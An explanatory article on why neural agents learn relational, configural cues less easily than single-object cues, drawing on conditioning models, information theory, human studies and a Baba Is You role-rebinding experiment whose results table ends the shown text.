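# Configural cues and single-object cues: why neural agents find relational rules harder to learn than local features

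## Agents that learn from images, and the cues they learn from

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Many agents use a neural network that receives an image at every step and selects an action, such as moving left or closing a robot's gripper. The right action usually depends on a *cue*, which is anything in the image that gives information about what to do. A cue can be a single object, such as a red traffic light, or it can be a *configural cue*, a set of objects that are meaningful only in combination, such as letters that spell a word. Neural agents often learn single-object cues more easily than configural cues, and researchers have offered several explanations.

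In *Investigating Flexible Role Binding in AI Agents*, Pennisi, Budiono and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of cue in a game on a six-by-six grid, which contains a white figure named Baba and a flag. On some levels the agent moves Baba and must reach the flag; on others it moves the flag and must reach Baba. The two objects look the same either way, so the agent needs another cue on the screen to tell which one it controls. In one version of the game, a green dot in a fixed cell means that the agent controls Baba, and an orange square there means that it controls the flag. The standard version instead has a row of word blocks along the top that spell either BABA IS YOU and FLAG IS WIN or FLAG IS YOU and BABA IS WIN. The blocks come from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game by Arvi Teikari that researchers still use to test agents. In the original game, as *Code over Words* (2026) describes, a rule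 holds only while three word blocks are lined up as noun, operator and property.

Both cues give the agent the same yes-or-no information, but it learned to play from unfamiliar positions when it had the marker and failed to when it had only the blocks.

Even a network powerful enough to read the blocks may not learn to do so, which could explain why the form of the cue matters so much. By the universal approximation theorems, a network with a single hidden layer, if it is wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. But the theorems show only that suitable *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside a network, exist. Training has to find those weights, usually from a random start.

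Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved that a deep network can be able to represent a function exactly and still fail to learn it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. They counted training as failing if the network's error had barely changed from its starting value after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Under some technical assumptions, gradient descent on a deep network fails in this way on any target that a three-layer network of bounded width cannot approximate even slightly better than a trivial guess. One such target is a zigzag function that a deep network can represent exactly.

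### How a network turns an image into an action

The agent in the grid game used a *convolutional network*, for years the default design for processing images. The network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the picture. At each position it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a map of where one local pattern occurs. Later layers apply further filters to these maps to combine patterns over larger areas. Because a filter has the same weights everywhere, a network that can detect a green dot in one corner can also detect it in the others.

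According to *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), local connections can lose global context and can, for example, push a network towards classifying objects by texture instead of shape. A dot can fit inside one filter's window, but a row of word blocks will usually span several, so a later layer has to combine the pieces.

A *transformer* instead splits its input into units called tokens and relates them through *attention*. For each token, the network computes how much weight to give every other token, then mixes in their contents using those weights. In the Vision Transformer of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the tokens are square patches of the image, so two patches at opposite edges can interact in the first layer.

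Attention lets a Vision Transformer compare patches directly however far apart they are, but the model has to learn which patches to compare and for what purpose. It starts training with no information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn all spatial relations between them from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this takes a lot of data. Their models scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size after training on about 1.3 million images, but approached or beat the best convolutional networks on several benchmarks after training on 14 to 300 million images.

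Whatever its design, an agent's network has two parts. The *encoder* turns the image into a list of numbers, the *features*. The *policy* maps what the agent observes to what it does, usually by giving each available action a probability. People often use "policy" for the whole chain from pixels to action and "policy head" for the last few layers. An agent may ignore a cue because the encoder has discarded it, or because the policy head does not use a feature that the encoder provides.

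### How the agent learns

In *supervised learning*, every training example comes with the right answer. A *loss function* measures how far the network's output is from that answer, and gradient descent then changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss most steeply. If θ stands for all the weights, L for the average loss and α for the step size, each update is

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ).

The gradient ∇L(θ) measures only how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. When no small change helps, the update is close to zero, even if a better solution exists elsewhere.

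An agent can learn in this way if someone supplies the right actions, which is called *imitation learning*. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the simplest form, *behavioural cloning*. An expert, who can be a person with a joystick or a program, performs the task. A recorder stores each situation with the action the expert took, and the network learns to reproduce the action from the situation. Imitation learning is particularly clean in a small grid game because a program can compute the best move for every position.

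In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. A reward is less informative than a correct answer because it measures how well things went without identifying the best action. It is also noisier because it can depend on many earlier moves. In a common algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the agent plays a batch of episodes and estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. The algorithm then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a limit to keep one lucky batch from changing the policy too much. The algorithm divides the new probability of an action by the old one and clips this ratio to between 1 −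 ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to push it any further in the same update.

Pennisi and colleagues trained their network both with PPO and by imitation of the computed best moves. The combination is useful because an agent that fails under PPO may have had bad luck with exploration or rewards. If it also fails under imitation, the problem must be in the data or the network.

### How to tell a rule from a memory

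A high score on the training examples proves little by itself, because a large network can *memorize*, in effect storing a separate answer for each picture it has seen. Researchers therefore use a *held-out test*, which measures performance only on situations kept out of training. A network that does well in training but badly on the held-out test has *overfitted*. In the grid game, the goal could appear in 60% of the cells during training and only in the remaining 40% during the test. One agent that used the word blocks completed 95% of the training levels but 4% of the test levels.

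A held-out test measures generalization only along the dimension the experimenter varied. Testing an agent on new goal positions shows whether it can apply a rule in new places, but not how well it would do with new objects or a new rule.

Researchers also cannot tell from scores where in the network a rule was lost, so they use a *linear probe*. They freeze the trained encoder, collect its features for many images, and fit a classifier that can only take a weighted sum of them. Pennisi and colleagues tried to predict from the features whether Baba or the flag was the controlled object. They ran the same probe on an encoder with random weights, because even an untrained network passes on some information about its input. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, though the policy may still ignore it. The features may also contain information in a form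 that a weighted sum cannot recover, so a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

### Four meanings of "harder to learn"

"Harder to learn" can mean that a network needs more training to learn a rule, that it fits the rule in training but does not generalize, that it learns an easier cue instead when both predict the answer, or that it cannot represent the rule at all. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these meanings, which call for different evidence and, more importantly, different remedies.

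The mildest claim is that learning is slow, and this applies to single objects too. In *Psychlab*, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a convolutional agent to point at a letter E on a simulated monitor. The agent needed less practice when the letter was large. They think the likely reason is that a convolutional network sums the learning signal over all image positions that share a filter, so an object that covers more of the image produces larger updates. Size alone would then make a row of word blocks easier to learn than a single dot.

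Learning speed can also depend on how many pieces of the input a rule combines. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a list of links between points and asked whether two marked points were connected. The links formed either one loop of 2n points or two separate loops of n points each, and any set of fewer than n links looks the same in both cases. The training needed grew roughly exponentially with n, which soon makes the task impractical to learn. Once n reached 7, a model with 10 million weights had not learned it after 100,000 steps. Every step used fresh examples, so memorization cannot explain the failure.

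In a *failure to generalize*, by contrast, training appears to succeed, as with the agent that scored 95% in training and 4% on the test. Longer training of the same kind may not help, because the loss on the training levels is already low and gradient descent changes the weights very little. A remedy has to prevent the network from reaching a low training loss with a solution that doesn't generalize, for instance by making the training levels too varied to memorize.

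A neural network can also *learn an easier cue instead of the rule*, even if it could learn the rule perfectly well when nothing else predicts the answer. Abbe and colleagues ran into this problem before they settled on loops. On randomly drawn networks of 24 points and 24 links, a transformer passed 80% test accuracy after about 2,000 steps, which looks like success at tracing paths. Their further tests indicated that it mostly relied on a shortcut, such as the number of links at each marked point, since well-connected points are more likely to have a path between them. An ordinary held-out test does not expose this, because the shortcut works there as well. Exposing it requires removing the easier cue, as the loops do, or building cases in which the rule and the easier cue predict different answers.

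Leibo and colleagues observed something similar in reinforcement learning. They showed their agent two objects, one worth a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. When the objects were the same size, the agent tended to find the better one. When the less valuable object was larger, the agent tended to settle on it and stay there. The larger object was a worse option rather than a rival cue to the same answer, but the same mechanism applies to cues. Whatever the agent learns first can remove the pressure to learn the rest.

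The strongest claim is that the network *cannot represent* the rule, so no amount or kind of training would help. A single successful training run refutes this for the network in question, and Pennisi and colleagues had one in which the same design, trained on more varied levels, completed 67% of the held-out levels using the word blocks. Limits on what a network can represent do exist. Abbe and colleagues review proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can, while a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input's length is enough to decide whether two points are connected. But these results describe what happens as inputs grow longer, so they have little bearing on a game with one small screen of fixed size.

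The combination of filters and rewards does not rule out learning arrangements in general, either. The agent of Leibo and colleagues learned almost perfectly to find a target that only a combination of features, such as colour and shape, distinguished from its neighbours, but that target was still a single object. Their test with Glass patterns comes closer to a true arrangement. In these patterns, pairs of dots line up along concentric circles, while the comparison image has randomly placed dots with the same average spacing, so no dot is informative by itself. The agent told the two apart about as well as a human observer who saw them at the same resolution, and both needed roughly half of the pattern to be intact.

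## What makes a cue configural

The word "configural" comes from research on *conditioning*, in which an animal or person learns that one event, such as a tone, predicts another, such as food. When several cues appear together, a learner could make a separate prediction from each cue and add them up, which psychologists call *elemental* learning. It could also make one prediction from the whole combination, which they call *configural* learning. To tell the two apart, psychologists devised tasks that a purely elemental learner cannot solve.

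### Adding up the elements

The best-known elemental theory is a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Essentially as Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025), in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, write it, every cue j that is present on a trial changes by

ΔV_j = αβ(λ − ΣV).

V_j is the cue's *associative strength*, or how strongly the cue by itself predicts the outcome. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The difference between λ and ΣV is the prediction error, which all the cues present share. The learning rates α and β scale the change in V_j.

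Suppose αβ is 0.2 and food follows a tone and a light, both new to the animal. The error on the first trial is 1, so each cue gains 0.2. On the second trial the cues together predict 0.4, so the error is 0.6 and each gains another 0.12. They level off at 0.5 each, where their sum is 1 and the error is zero. If the tone had already predicted the food perfectly, the error would have been zero from the start and the light would have gained nothing. Animals show this effect, called *blocking*, and the model became influential partly because it explains the effect.

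*An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) describes the Rescorla-Wagner model as a version of the delta rule, an early method for training neural networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Any network of that kind therefore also fails on problems the model cannot learn.

An elemental learner cannot solve *negative patterning*, in which food follows cue A alone and cue B alone, but not the two together. Psychologists write this as A+, B+, AB−. The learner would need V_A = 1, V_B = 1 and V_A + V_B = 0, which is impossible. Glautier, Menneer and colleagues show in *Flexible Configural Learning of Non-Linear Discriminations and Detection of Stimulus Compounds* that it cannot even respond less to the pair than to A alone while still responding to B alone, because the first requires a negative V_B and the second a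 positive one. If the three kinds of trial are equally frequent, a strength of 1/3 for each cue gives the smallest average squared error. The learner then expects food twice as strongly after the pair as after either cue alone, even though food never follows the pair.

The contradiction can be avoided by treating the experimental chamber as a cue that is present on every trial. If the chamber has a strength of 2 and A and B have −1 each, the learner correctly predicts 2 − 1 = 1 for either cue alone and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the pair. But it would then expect food most strongly when neither cue is on, and an animal spends much of a session in that situation without getting any. Counting those periods as trials forces the chamber's strength to 0, which brings back the contradiction.

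A *biconditional discrimination* has no such loophole. It uses four cues in four pairs, AX+, BY+, AY− and BX−, so an elemental learner has to satisfy

V_A + V_X = 1
V_B + V_Y = 1
V_A + V_Y = 0
V_B + V_X = 0.

Adding the first two equations gives V_A + V_B + V_X + V_Y = 2, but adding the last two gives 0 for the same sum. A constant cue does not remove this contradiction because it adds the same amount to both totals. A response threshold does not help either. Both rewarded pairs would have to lie above the threshold and both unrewarded pairs below it, which is impossible because the learner's predictions for the two sets of pairs have the same total. An elemental learner can do no better than predict 0.5 for every pair.

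### Two ways to repair the model

Rats and people can solve both kinds of task, so learning must involve more than adding up elements. The smaller change to the theory keeps the Rescorla-Wagner rule and adds a *unique cue*, an extra element present only when a particular combination is. In negative patterning, A and B can then each have a strength of 1 and their pair's unique cue a strength of −2, so the pair's total is 0. In the biconditional discrimination, one solution gives each of the four cues a strength of 0.25, each rewarded pair's unique cue 0.5, and each unrewarded pair's unique cue −0.5.

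Someone has to supply the unique cues, and there can be very many of them. Twenty elements form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. Hoppe and colleagues discuss this growth as a major problem for networks without intermediate layers. A hidden layer solves it, since training can build units for the combinations that matter, but it is then hard to see which combinations the network has learned. The agents in this literature have many hidden layers, so the number of combinations does not mean they must fail. They do, however, need to build a representation of the relevant combination, which a single-object cue does not require.

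In John Pearce's more radical repair, individual elements no longer acquire strength. Each distinct pattern of cues has its own unit, and only the unit for the pattern now present changes in strength. The prediction for a pattern is the strength of its own unit plus the strength that generalizes to it from similar patterns, as Melchers sets out in *Asymptotic Predictions of the Pearce-Model for Negative Patterning*. Pearce measured similarity as c²/(xy), where x and y are the numbers of cues in the two patterns and c is the number they share. The similarity of A and AB is 1²/(1 × 2) = 1/2, and that of A and B is 0.

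Negative patterning now has a solution, in which the units for A and B each have a strength of 2 and the unit for AB has a strength of −2. The prediction for A is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1, and the prediction for AB is −2 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 0. In the biconditional discrimination, pairs that share a cue have a similarity of 1/4. In its solution, the unit for each rewarded pair has a strength of 4/3 and the unit for each unrewarded pair has a strength of −2/3.

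Brudan and colleagues compared all three models with people's predictions. They analysed data from 174 participants, who learned which foods made a creature happy or sad. Foods A and B each usually produced one of these reactions. One group then saw A and B together 16 times, while a control group saw A alone 16 times, both with no reaction. By the end, almost nobody in either group predicted a reaction. When A appeared alone against a new background, the group that had seen the pair went back to predicting the reaction much more often than the control group did.

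That result makes sense if people had learned that the *pair* produces nothing. It is hard to explain if learning is elemental, because A should then have lost its strength while it was part of the pair. Over the whole experiment, both configural models fitted the predictions better than the elemental model did, and Pearce's fitted best.

### A definition in bits

The conditioning models describe how a learner works, but a definition of a configural cue should apply to the task regardless of the learner. Information theory provides such a definition. The uncertainty, or *entropy*, of an answer is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. A yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit. The information a cue carries is how much knowing the cue reduces the entropy on average.

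A set of elements is a configural cue if each element alone carries zero bits about the answer and the set as a whole carries more than zero. The biconditional discrimination is the simplest example:

| First element | Second element | Share of trials | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 1/4 | 1 |
| A | Y | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | X | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | Y | 1/4 | 1 |

Before seeing either element, a learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, since half of the answers are 1. If the first element is A, two rows remain, one with each answer, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit. The same is true of B, X and Y, so each element on its own provides zero bits of information about the answer. Seeing both elements leaves a single row, so the pair provides the full bit.

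This definition explains why adding up elements fails. An element that carries zero bits is uncorrelated with the answer. If this is true of every element, the weighted sum with the smallest squared error gives them all a weight of zero and always predicts the average answer. This result does not apply to gradient descent on the same four rows in a network with hidden layers, because such a network is not limited to weighted sums of its inputs.

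Whether a cue is configural also depends on how often each combination occurs. Suppose that A and B each appear with X four times as often as with Y, while the answers stay as they are in the table. The answer is then 1 on 80% of trials after A and on 20% after B. The first element alone gives about 0.28 bits of information about the answer, and a learner that ignores the second element is right 80% of the time. Careless selection of training examples can therefore stop a cue from being configural, even though the rule is the same.

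Negative patterning, the textbook configural task, is a mixed case because each cue alone can partly predict food. With equal numbers of A+ trials (A with food), B+ trials (B with food) and AB− trials (both cues without food), food is certain when A is absent and has a probability of one half when A is present. The same holds for B. Each cue alone therefore carries about 0.25 bits of information about food, compared with 0.92 bits for the two together. If trials with neither cue and no food are added and are as frequent as each of the other three kinds, the information in each cue alone falls to zero.

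A cue with three or more elements can be configural whether or not some smaller group of them is informative. In the loop problem that Abbe and colleagues gave to transformers, no set of fewer than n links was informative. In other tasks, any two elements out of ten might be enough.

### Degrees of configurality

In most real images, nearly every element is at least slightly informative, so one way to measure how configural a cue is is to subtract the sum of the information in each element from the information in the whole set. The difference equals all of the information for a purely configural pair, and zero for two independent elements that each answer a separate part of the question. It can also be negative when elements repeat the same information. For example, two identical green dots that carry 1 bit each also carry 1 bit together, which gives −1 bit.

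In *More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Duncan, Doll and colleagues (2018) created two versions of a forecasting game that differ greatly on this measure. On each trial, players saw two of four abstract symbols and predicted sun or rain. The table gives the chance of sun.

| Symbols | Inseparable task | Separable task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% |
| B | 50% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 45% |
| D | 50% | 25% |
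| A with B | 80% | 80% |
| A with C | 20% | 70% |
| D with B | 20% | 30% |
| D with C | 80% | 20% |

The game also included the pairs AD and BC, for which the chance of sun was 50% in both versions. If the other four pairs are equally frequent, a pair carries about 0.28 bits of information about the weather in the inseparable task, and no single symbol carries any. In the separable task a pair carries about 0.20 bits, but knowing only whether it contains A or D provides 0.19 of them, so a player who ignores B and C loses almost no information.

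### What a configural cue is not

A *conjunction* such as "red and square" also needs two features, but each is informative on its own. If half of the objects are red, half are square and the two features are independent, whether an object is a red square has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and colour alone provides 0.31 of them. An elemental learner can solve the task by giving each feature a strength of 0.5 and answering yes when the total exceeds 0.75. About 0.19 bits come only from the combination, but a learner that starts with colour has already made progress towards the right answer.

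Spatial relations are often less configural than they look. Suppose that a circle and a square occupy two of three heights at random, and the question is whether the circle is above the square. A circle at the top must be above and a circle at the bottom must be below, so the circle's height alone provides two thirds of a bit of information about the answer. Kittur, Hummel and Holyoak (2004), in *Feature- vs. Relation-Defined Categories*, had to allow for this problem when they asked students to sort pictures of an octagon and a square by relations such as which shape was bigger. They calculated that a student who followed a single feature, such as the octagon's size, could get 67% or 83% correct, depending on the condition. Both scores fell below their criterion for having learned the relations, which was at least seven correct answers out of eight in two consecutive blocks.

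*Same-different relations* fit the definition exactly if the objects are chosen carefully. Replacing X with A and Y with B in the four-row table gives the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, with the answer 1 for "same". Neither object alone gives any information about the answer. A learner could pass by memorizing the four pairs, but one that knew what "same" means could also judge two objects it had never seen. The definition in bits covers only the information in the cue, so it does not distinguish these two ways of using it.

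A *context cue* changes the meaning of another cue. If a red button pays out in one room and a blue button in another, the room and the button form the four-row table, and the cue is configural. If the red button pays out in one room and nothing pays out in the other, the room and the button form a conjunction, and the room is informative by itself. Duncan and colleagues treat context as a configuration of items. In one of their examples, alcohol, a bar and friends together trigger a habit that none would trigger alone.

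*Compositional sentences* add the further demand that the meaning follow from the words and their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so no word by itself shows who is biting. But a reader who knows English can work out "dog bites postman" without having seen it before. By contrast, nothing about A and X explains why food follows them, so a learner has to find out about each new pair separately. The word blocks in the grid game are compositional in this sense, although an agent that only ever sees two rules doesn't need to treat them that way.

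### Hard cases

The definition doesn't specify what counts as an element. Hoppe and colleagues note that researchers never really settled which percepts are basic enough to qualify, and suggest treating "elemental" as a relative term. A cue can therefore be configural at one level of description and elemental at another.

A face is an arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, and many people have similar versions of each. But a face is not purely configural, because a scar or an unusual eye colour can identify someone on its own. Recognizing one person among many strangers may depend mostly on the arrangement, while telling two people apart when only one has a beard does not depend on it.

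Whether a cue is configural depends on the level of description. CAT and ACT contain the same letters, so only their order distinguishes the two words. For a practised reader, or a language model that receives common words as single tokens, each word is one element. The same difficulty then arises with sentences that contain the same words in a different order.

A cue that depends only on one object's position is a single-object cue, though it can look configural because "left" means left of something. For example, if a dot on the left of the screen means 1 and a dot on the right means 0, the dot and its position carry the full bit without any other object. The cue is still uninformative to a network that averages its filter responses over the whole image, because the averaging removes the dot's position before the last layer.

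The row of word blocks raises the same question. Both rules use the same blocks, so knowing which blocks are present doesn't identify the rule, and the cue is configural over blocks. But if the row always occupies the same cells, the word in the first cell is enough to identify the rule. If an agent still failed with such a row, the lack of information in single elements could not fully explain the failure.

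A network may have learned to treat a pair of objects as one. If a hidden unit responds only when A and X appear together, the layers after it receive a single cue, so the pair is elemental in the network's features even though it is still configural in the pixels. A linear probe can test for this because it is itself an elemental learner. If the probe can decode a configural cue from an encoder's features, the encoder has already combined the objects.

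### People and animals

Duncan and colleagues had 26 adults play both forecasting games, for 240 trials each, while a scanner measured their brain activity. Before each game, the researchers told the players whether to learn about the combinations or the single symbols. Players ended up choosing the likelier weather 76% of the time in the inseparable task and 80% in the separable one, so needing the combination reduced their accuracy only slightly. Correct answers also took longer in the inseparable task, averaging 1.17 seconds compared with 1.10 in the separable one.

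To find out how people had learned, the researchers fitted a reinforcement learning model that kept one set of values for symbols and another for pairs. In the inseparable task, 25 of the 26 players relied more on pair values. About half did so in the separable task, although the instructions had recommended learning the single symbols. These players did about as well as the others but answered more slowly. The same people did not favour pairs in both tasks, which suggests that the habit came more from the task than from a fixed trait.

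The scans pointed to the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering events and relations between things. In both tasks, people who relied more on pairs showed a stronger link between activity at the front of the hippocampus and choices based on pair values. Its activity also rose and fell more closely with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning from reward. In the inseparable task, the pattern of hippocampal activity matched the pair on the screen better than it matched the individual symbols.

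These are correlations in a small group, and several are only just statistically significant. Within individual players, hippocampal activity was reliably linked to pair-based choices only in the separable task, where nobody needed pairs. Damage to the hippocampus is a stronger test of whether it is necessary. *Intact negative patterning in rats* (2000) reports that lesions of the hippocampus or of the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to it, reliably impair spatial learning but not negative patterning. The hippocampus may therefore take part in configural learning without being the only system capable of it.

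People were less successful when nobody told them to look for combinations. In one experiment, 36 adults chose between pictures that differed in colour, pattern and shape, and only all three features together identified the better picture. In the first block of 80 trials, their choices fitted a model that learns a value for each feature. Such a model could not solve the task, and they ended the block only 57% correct. In a later block of the same kind, their choices fitted a model that learns a value for each whole object, but they still did no better than chance. Other experiments with longer and more complex tasks have also found that people learn feature values first and object values later.

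Starting with features is a sensible strategy, even if it sometimes fails. Each picture in that experiment belonged to a pair that appeared only 20 times in a block, so a learner that tracks whole objects could update its value for each picture at most 20 times. A learner that tracks features can update its values for a colour, a pattern and a shape on every trial, and apply them to all the pictures that share those features. When a single feature predicts the reward, the feature learner will learn much faster.

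Some configural tasks are harder than others. *Negative patterning is easier than a biconditional discrimination* (Harris, Livesey and colleagues, 2008) reports this difference in rats trained for 50 days. *Fluid Abilities and Rule Learning* (Baetu, Burns and colleagues, 2018) reports that students also had more trouble with the biconditional task, even with more time to look at the cues. Informative single cues do not explain the difference, because both studies mixed negative patterning with *positive patterning*, in which the outcome follows two other cues together but neither of them alone. If all six kinds of trial are equally frequent, each cue carries zero bits, just as in the biconditional task. People may find patterning easier because they can solve it with a simple rule, that two cues together mean the opposite of what each means alone. Pearce's similarity measure by itself would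 suggest the reverse order, because AX and AY in the biconditional task are less alike than A and AB in patterning and should be easier to tell apart.

Comparisons with elemental tasks need more care. In pilot work by Glautier and colleagues, people learned a task with four pairs of cues more slowly when it was biconditional than when one cue in each pair determined the answer. These two tasks are closely matched, since both use the same number of cues and pairs. Many other comparisons are less closely matched. *Sampling Capacity Underlies Individual Differences in Human Associative Learning* lists the number of stimuli, their complexity and the similarity of the compounds as further sources of difficulty, and any of these can differ between a configural task and its control.

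Attention may add to the problem. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* trained people on biconditional cues, then measured how readily they learned something new about each one. People treated these cues much like cues that had predicted nothing reliably, even though every pair had predicted its outcome. Attention seems to depend on how well each cue predicts by itself, which is little help when only the combination matters.

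People do get better at configural tasks with practice. Baetu and colleagues gave 73 students one biconditional task and then another with new cues. On a scale from 0 (no discrimination) to 1 (perfect performance), the students' discrimination score was about 0.19 higher on the second task. No simple rule carried over from the first task, so the students had apparently become more inclined to look for combinations. Glautier and colleagues also found that learning one configural task helped with a different one, but they did not find that it made people better at recognizing briefly flashed pairs. Practice seems to change how people use what they have seen, after the first second or two of processing.

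Kittur and colleagues found that people had trouble learning relational categories when no single relation held for every member. In their experiment, the octagon could be bigger, darker, higher or in front. In the difficult condition, each member had three of the four relations typical of its category. Only five of seven students learned these categories within 600 trials, and the group took longer than the others. Everyone learned the categories when one relation held for every member, and everyone learned the corresponding categories defined by features, even when no feature was common to all members.

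Kittur and colleagues think people learn relational categories by comparing examples and keeping the relations they share. If the examples have relations 1, 2 and 3, then 2, 3 and 4, then 1, 3 and 4, then 1, 2 and 4, the shared set shrinks to 2 and 3, then to 3, then to nothing. A group of seven is too small to show how often people fail to learn such categories. Jung and Hummel (2015) say in *Revisiting Wittgenstein's puzzle* that roughly half the people across several studies eventually learned them.

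People learn these categories much more easily when they are asked a different question. Jung and Hummel (2014), in *Making Probabilistic Relational Categories Learnable*, showed 153 people similar pictures of a circle and a square. Some had to decide whether each picture belonged to category A or B, and others whether the circle or the square was "winning". The correct responses were the same in both tasks, but people learned much better when they had to find the winner. This is probably because the question about winning suggests a relation that all members of a category share. Being bigger, darker, higher or in front can each count as a point, and in every picture the winning shape has three of the four points.

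Jung and Hummel argue that learning by association is too weak to acquire relational concepts, because nobody ever sees "larger than" apart from particular things. This difficulty is almost the opposite of the elemental learner's. A Rescorla-Wagner learner could solve the task by adding up four inputs if they already indicated which shape was bigger, darker, higher and in front. Jung and Hummel's argument is strongest against models that link the features they are given directly to answers. A network with hidden layers can form new features, so researchers have to test whether it acquires relations that apply to new objects.

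In the four-row table, each element appears on half of the trials and each pair on only a quarter, so any learner, whether a rat, a student or a network, gets less experience of each combination than of its parts. Part of the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of cue therefore comes from the task rather than from artificial networks, and starting with the parts is a reasonable way to learn it.

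The human evidence does not fully explain the results in the grid game. It mostly shows that people take longer to learn configurations, or that they try simpler cues first. The agent that used word blocks learned its training levels almost perfectly but failed when the goal appeared in new cells. Most of the experiments on people and animals tested them on combinations they had already practised, so their results are more comparable to the agent's training score than to its held-out test score.

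## The role-rebinding experiment: word blocks against a single coloured marker

*Role binding* means assigning a role, such as "the thing I control" or "the goal", to a particular object. People do it easily. For example, children can treat two hats on the street as goalposts during a game. Pennisi and colleagues built their grid game to test whether a standard convolutional agent could learn to bind roles to objects and then swap those roles from one level to the next.

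The experiment compared three tasks. In *no rebinding*, the agent always moves Baba to the flag, so it only has to learn where the flag is relative to Baba. In *object substitution*, it moves Baba to a flag on some levels and a rock to a skull on others. Each object keeps its role, so the agent can tell what it controls by appearance alone. In *role rebinding*, Baba and the flag swap roles, and only the word blocks show which one the agent controls and which is the goal. An agent completes a level if the object it controls reaches the goal within 20 steps. Crossing an open six-by-six space takes at most ten steps, so the limit leaves room for detours.

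The network follows a design best known for playing Atari games. A stack of convolutional layers feeds a fully connected layer, in which every unit has a separate weight for every number in the feature maps. Because convolution treats all positions alike, Pennisi and colleagues expected such a network to cope with goals in new cells unless it had overfitted. Convolution doesn't guarantee this, however. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested many convolutional networks and found only one, DenseNet-121, that could recognize objects in untrained positions because of its design alone. The others could learn to do so from suitable training data. In the grid game, a filter that detects the flag will detect it in any cell, but the fully connected layer still has to learn what a flag in each cell implies. The two easier tasks therefore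 serve as controls that measure how well the agent handles new positions when its role is not in doubt.

### What the agent has to work out

The row of word blocks is a configural cue only if the two rules can come in either order, because in a fixed order the first block would be enough to identify the controlled object. With both orders, there are four possible rows:

| Row | First noun | First property | Controlled object |
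|---|---|---|---|
| BABA IS YOU, FLAG IS WIN | BABA | YOU | Baba |
| FLAG IS WIN, BABA IS YOU | FLAG | WIN | Baba |
| FLAG IS YOU, BABA IS WIN | FLAG | YOU | Flag |
| BABA IS WIN, FLAG IS YOU | BABA | WIN | Flag |

When all four arrangements are equally frequent, the first noun carries zero bits about which object is controlled, because BABA appears once with each answer and so does FLAG. The first property alone also carries zero bits, but the two together carry the full bit. This pattern is an *exclusive-or*, and it has the same structure as the biconditional discrimination that an elemental learner cannot solve. The second noun and the second property add no information, because each is whichever word the first rule left out.

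Two figures from the experiment imply that the words appeared in both orders. Pennisi and colleagues say that the game has half as many states when a coloured marker replaces the words as the sign of the role. There are two markers, so there must have been four rows of words. They also say that their training set of about 2,900 examples was 98% of the available levels. If the goal could stand in 21 of the 36 cells (60%, rounded down) and the controlled object in any of the other 35, four rows give 21 × 35 × 4 = 2,940 levels, whereas two rows would give only 1,470. This is an inference, but the numbers fit well. If both orders did occur, the agent did not fail simply by overlooking an informative first word.

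The agent also did not have to combine words from opposite ends of the screen. If the six blocks stand side by side, the third and fourth are enough to identify the object it controls. The agent controls Baba if these two blocks read YOU FLAG or WIN BABA, and the flag if they read YOU BABA or WIN FLAG.

Knowing its role does not tell the agent where to go. Suppose that the flag is three cells to the right of Baba. An agent that controls Baba should go right, and one that controls the flag should go left. If x_B and x_F are the columns of Baba and the flag, and r is +1 when the agent controls Baba and −1 when it controls the flag, the horizontal distance it has to cover is

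r (x_F − x_B),

with a negative number meaning left. The vertical distance works the same way. Swapping the roles reverses every correct move, so the agent has to combine the role with the positions of two objects even when a green dot announces the role.

The words lengthen this combination by one factor. Let n be +1 if the first noun is BABA and −1 if it is FLAG, and let p be +1 if the first property is YOU and −1 if it is WIN. Then r = np, and the distance becomes

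n p (x_F − x_B).

The dot is a single-object cue to the role but not to the right move, so the experiment compares a joint rule with a longer joint rule. A difference between them therefore cannot show that the network is unable to learn joint rules at all.

### Results with the words alone

The agent trained by PPO did well on both control tasks and badly on role rebinding:

| Task | Training steps | Success in training | Success on the test |
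|---|---|---|---|
| No rebinding | 0.5 million | 100% | 96% |
| Object substitution | 1 million | 98% | 94% |
| Role rebinding, regularized | 1 million | 38% | 15% |
| Role rebinding, not regularized | 1 million | 95% | 4% |

Pennisi and colleagues tried several measures against overfitting (*regularization*), including dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Their best test result over many configurations was 15%, lower than the 22% completed by an agent that moved at random.

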